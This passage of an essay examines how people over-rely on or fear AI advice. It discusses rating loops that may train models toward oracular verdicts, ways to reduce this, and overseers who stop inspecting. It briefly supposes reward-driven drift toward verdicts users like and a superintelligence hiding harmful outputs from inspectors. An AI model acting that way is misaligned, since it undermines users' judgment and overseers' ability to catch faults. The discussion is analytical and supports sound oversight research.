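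Gradual retirement also suits only planned replacements. If a system turns out to be dangerous, its operators can't leave it running for three months while users get used to losing it. They need to decide beforehand who can switch it off and on what grounds, and those people shouldn't be its most devoted users. It would also help to have another way to do the system's work, so that hospitals and power stations can keep running without it.

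### Rewarding verdicts

Users help oversee AI systems when they rate answers, because developers use the ratings in training. If users give high ratings to a system for taking over their judgment, training may make it do so more often, and users may then get used to handing over more. Their ratings would then make rating less effective as a way to correct AI.

Cheng and colleagues suspect a loop of this kind, in which oracular answers, those that settle a personal question for the user, lead users to ask for more of them, and users' approval then carries the pattern into training. Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Users gave above-average ratings to many of the risky conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, and people in Cheng's experiment slightly preferred answers that gave a verdict.

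Cheng and colleagues also found two ways to make models less oracular. A model gives an oracular answer to "Should I do a PhD?" if it tells the user to do one, and a less oracular answer if it describes the programmes or helps the user think through the choice. One method was to tell the model in the prompt that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. The other was to retrain four small models on pairs of answers in which the preferred one left the judgment to the user.

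But the models that became least oracular also got the lowest scores for quality. The scores came from a reward model, which works much like the preference model that Sharma and colleagues used, and were lower partly because the models asked clarifying questions instead of answering at once. Training a model to raise its score might therefore push it back toward giving verdicts. This is the most direct evidence for the loop, but choosing answers with a preference model made little difference in Sharma's test.

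When Cheng and colleagues had models predict what the user wanted before answering, three large commercial models predicted a fast answer 47–58% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the small models. Yet few of the people who shared their chat histories said they wanted AI to tell them what to do.

Developers could easily ask raters which answer better helps them think for themselves, because the preference for verdicts disappeared when Cheng and colleagues asked people a similar question. The researchers didn't follow successive generations of a model, so they can't show that the loop operates over time. They also didn't test whether less oracular answers lead people to ask for fewer verdicts or make better decisions.

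The evidence is better for directly supporting people's own decisions. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on bad advice if they had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's recommendation. Explanations are less dependable. They can increase over-reliance, though they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. They are therefore more likely to help a programmer, who can test the code, than a woman deciding whether to leave her husband, who has no similar way to test the AI's reasons.

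The evidence for deciding before consulting an AI is limited, because researchers can measure over-reliance only where they know the right answer, which they don't for most personal and moral questions. Still, someone who writes down what she thinks before consulting a chatbot can at least see afterwards whether it changed her mind, and ask herself why. Companies may be reluctant to require this step if people prefer quick verdicts, since a rival could leave it out.

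### Fear of a hostile judge

Treating AI as a parent could also make people fear it rather than trust it too much, since parents can be frightening. Uyar notes that a god can help and protect people, or control and punish them. Someone who saw AI as a hostile judge might refuse its help even when it was useful, or decide that nothing people did could make any difference.

Automation researchers call the refusal of useful help "disuse" and over-reliance "misuse". *Trusting the Tool* says that false alarms often cause disuse. A nurse who has heard a monitor go off fifty times for no reason may ignore it when the patient is in trouble. She is annoyed with the monitor, not afraid of it. Disuse can therefore occur without anyone seeing the machine as a frightening parent, just as automation bias can occur without anyone seeing it as a loving one.

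The evidence for fatalism is also indirect. One example is the link between hopelessness and insecurity with God among seriously ill adults. In Shepherd and Kay's last study, people chose from a list of 18 ways to get through the recession, such as growing food or walking dogs. Those who had read the simple account of the economy ticked about seven, and those who had read the technical one ticked about five. The second group felt more helpless, but they responded by trusting the government more. Helplessness can therefore lead to trust as well as despair, perhaps depending on whether people think those in charge mean them well.

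In the inspection example, the fatalist and the trusting overseer both stop inspecting. An inspection is worth doing only if there are enough harmful outputs to find and a good enough chance of catching them. The trusting overseer stops because she thinks there is almost nothing to find, and the fatalist because she thinks a superintelligence would hide its harmful outputs too well for her to catch any. Neither will discover her mistake, and someone who saw only the empty inspection log couldn't tell them apart.

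A merely suspicious overseer is better off. If she believes the rate of harm is 20% when it is really 1%, she will inspect everything and waste half a unit per output, but she will gradually learn from the inspections that she was wrong. Someone too suspicious to use the system at all won't get this correction. She may turn down good medical advice for years without learning what it would have done for her.

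The trusting overseer needs to see the system's failures, but these people need different evidence. The fatalist needs to see that checking works, for example from a public record of faults that inspectors found and developers fixed. The person who refuses all help could first try the system on something they can verify, such as a diagnosis that a biopsy will soon confirm or rule out. Evaluators should also report their false alarms and correct them quickly, because people who have heard too many are likely to ignore the next warning or give up on a system that could have helped them.
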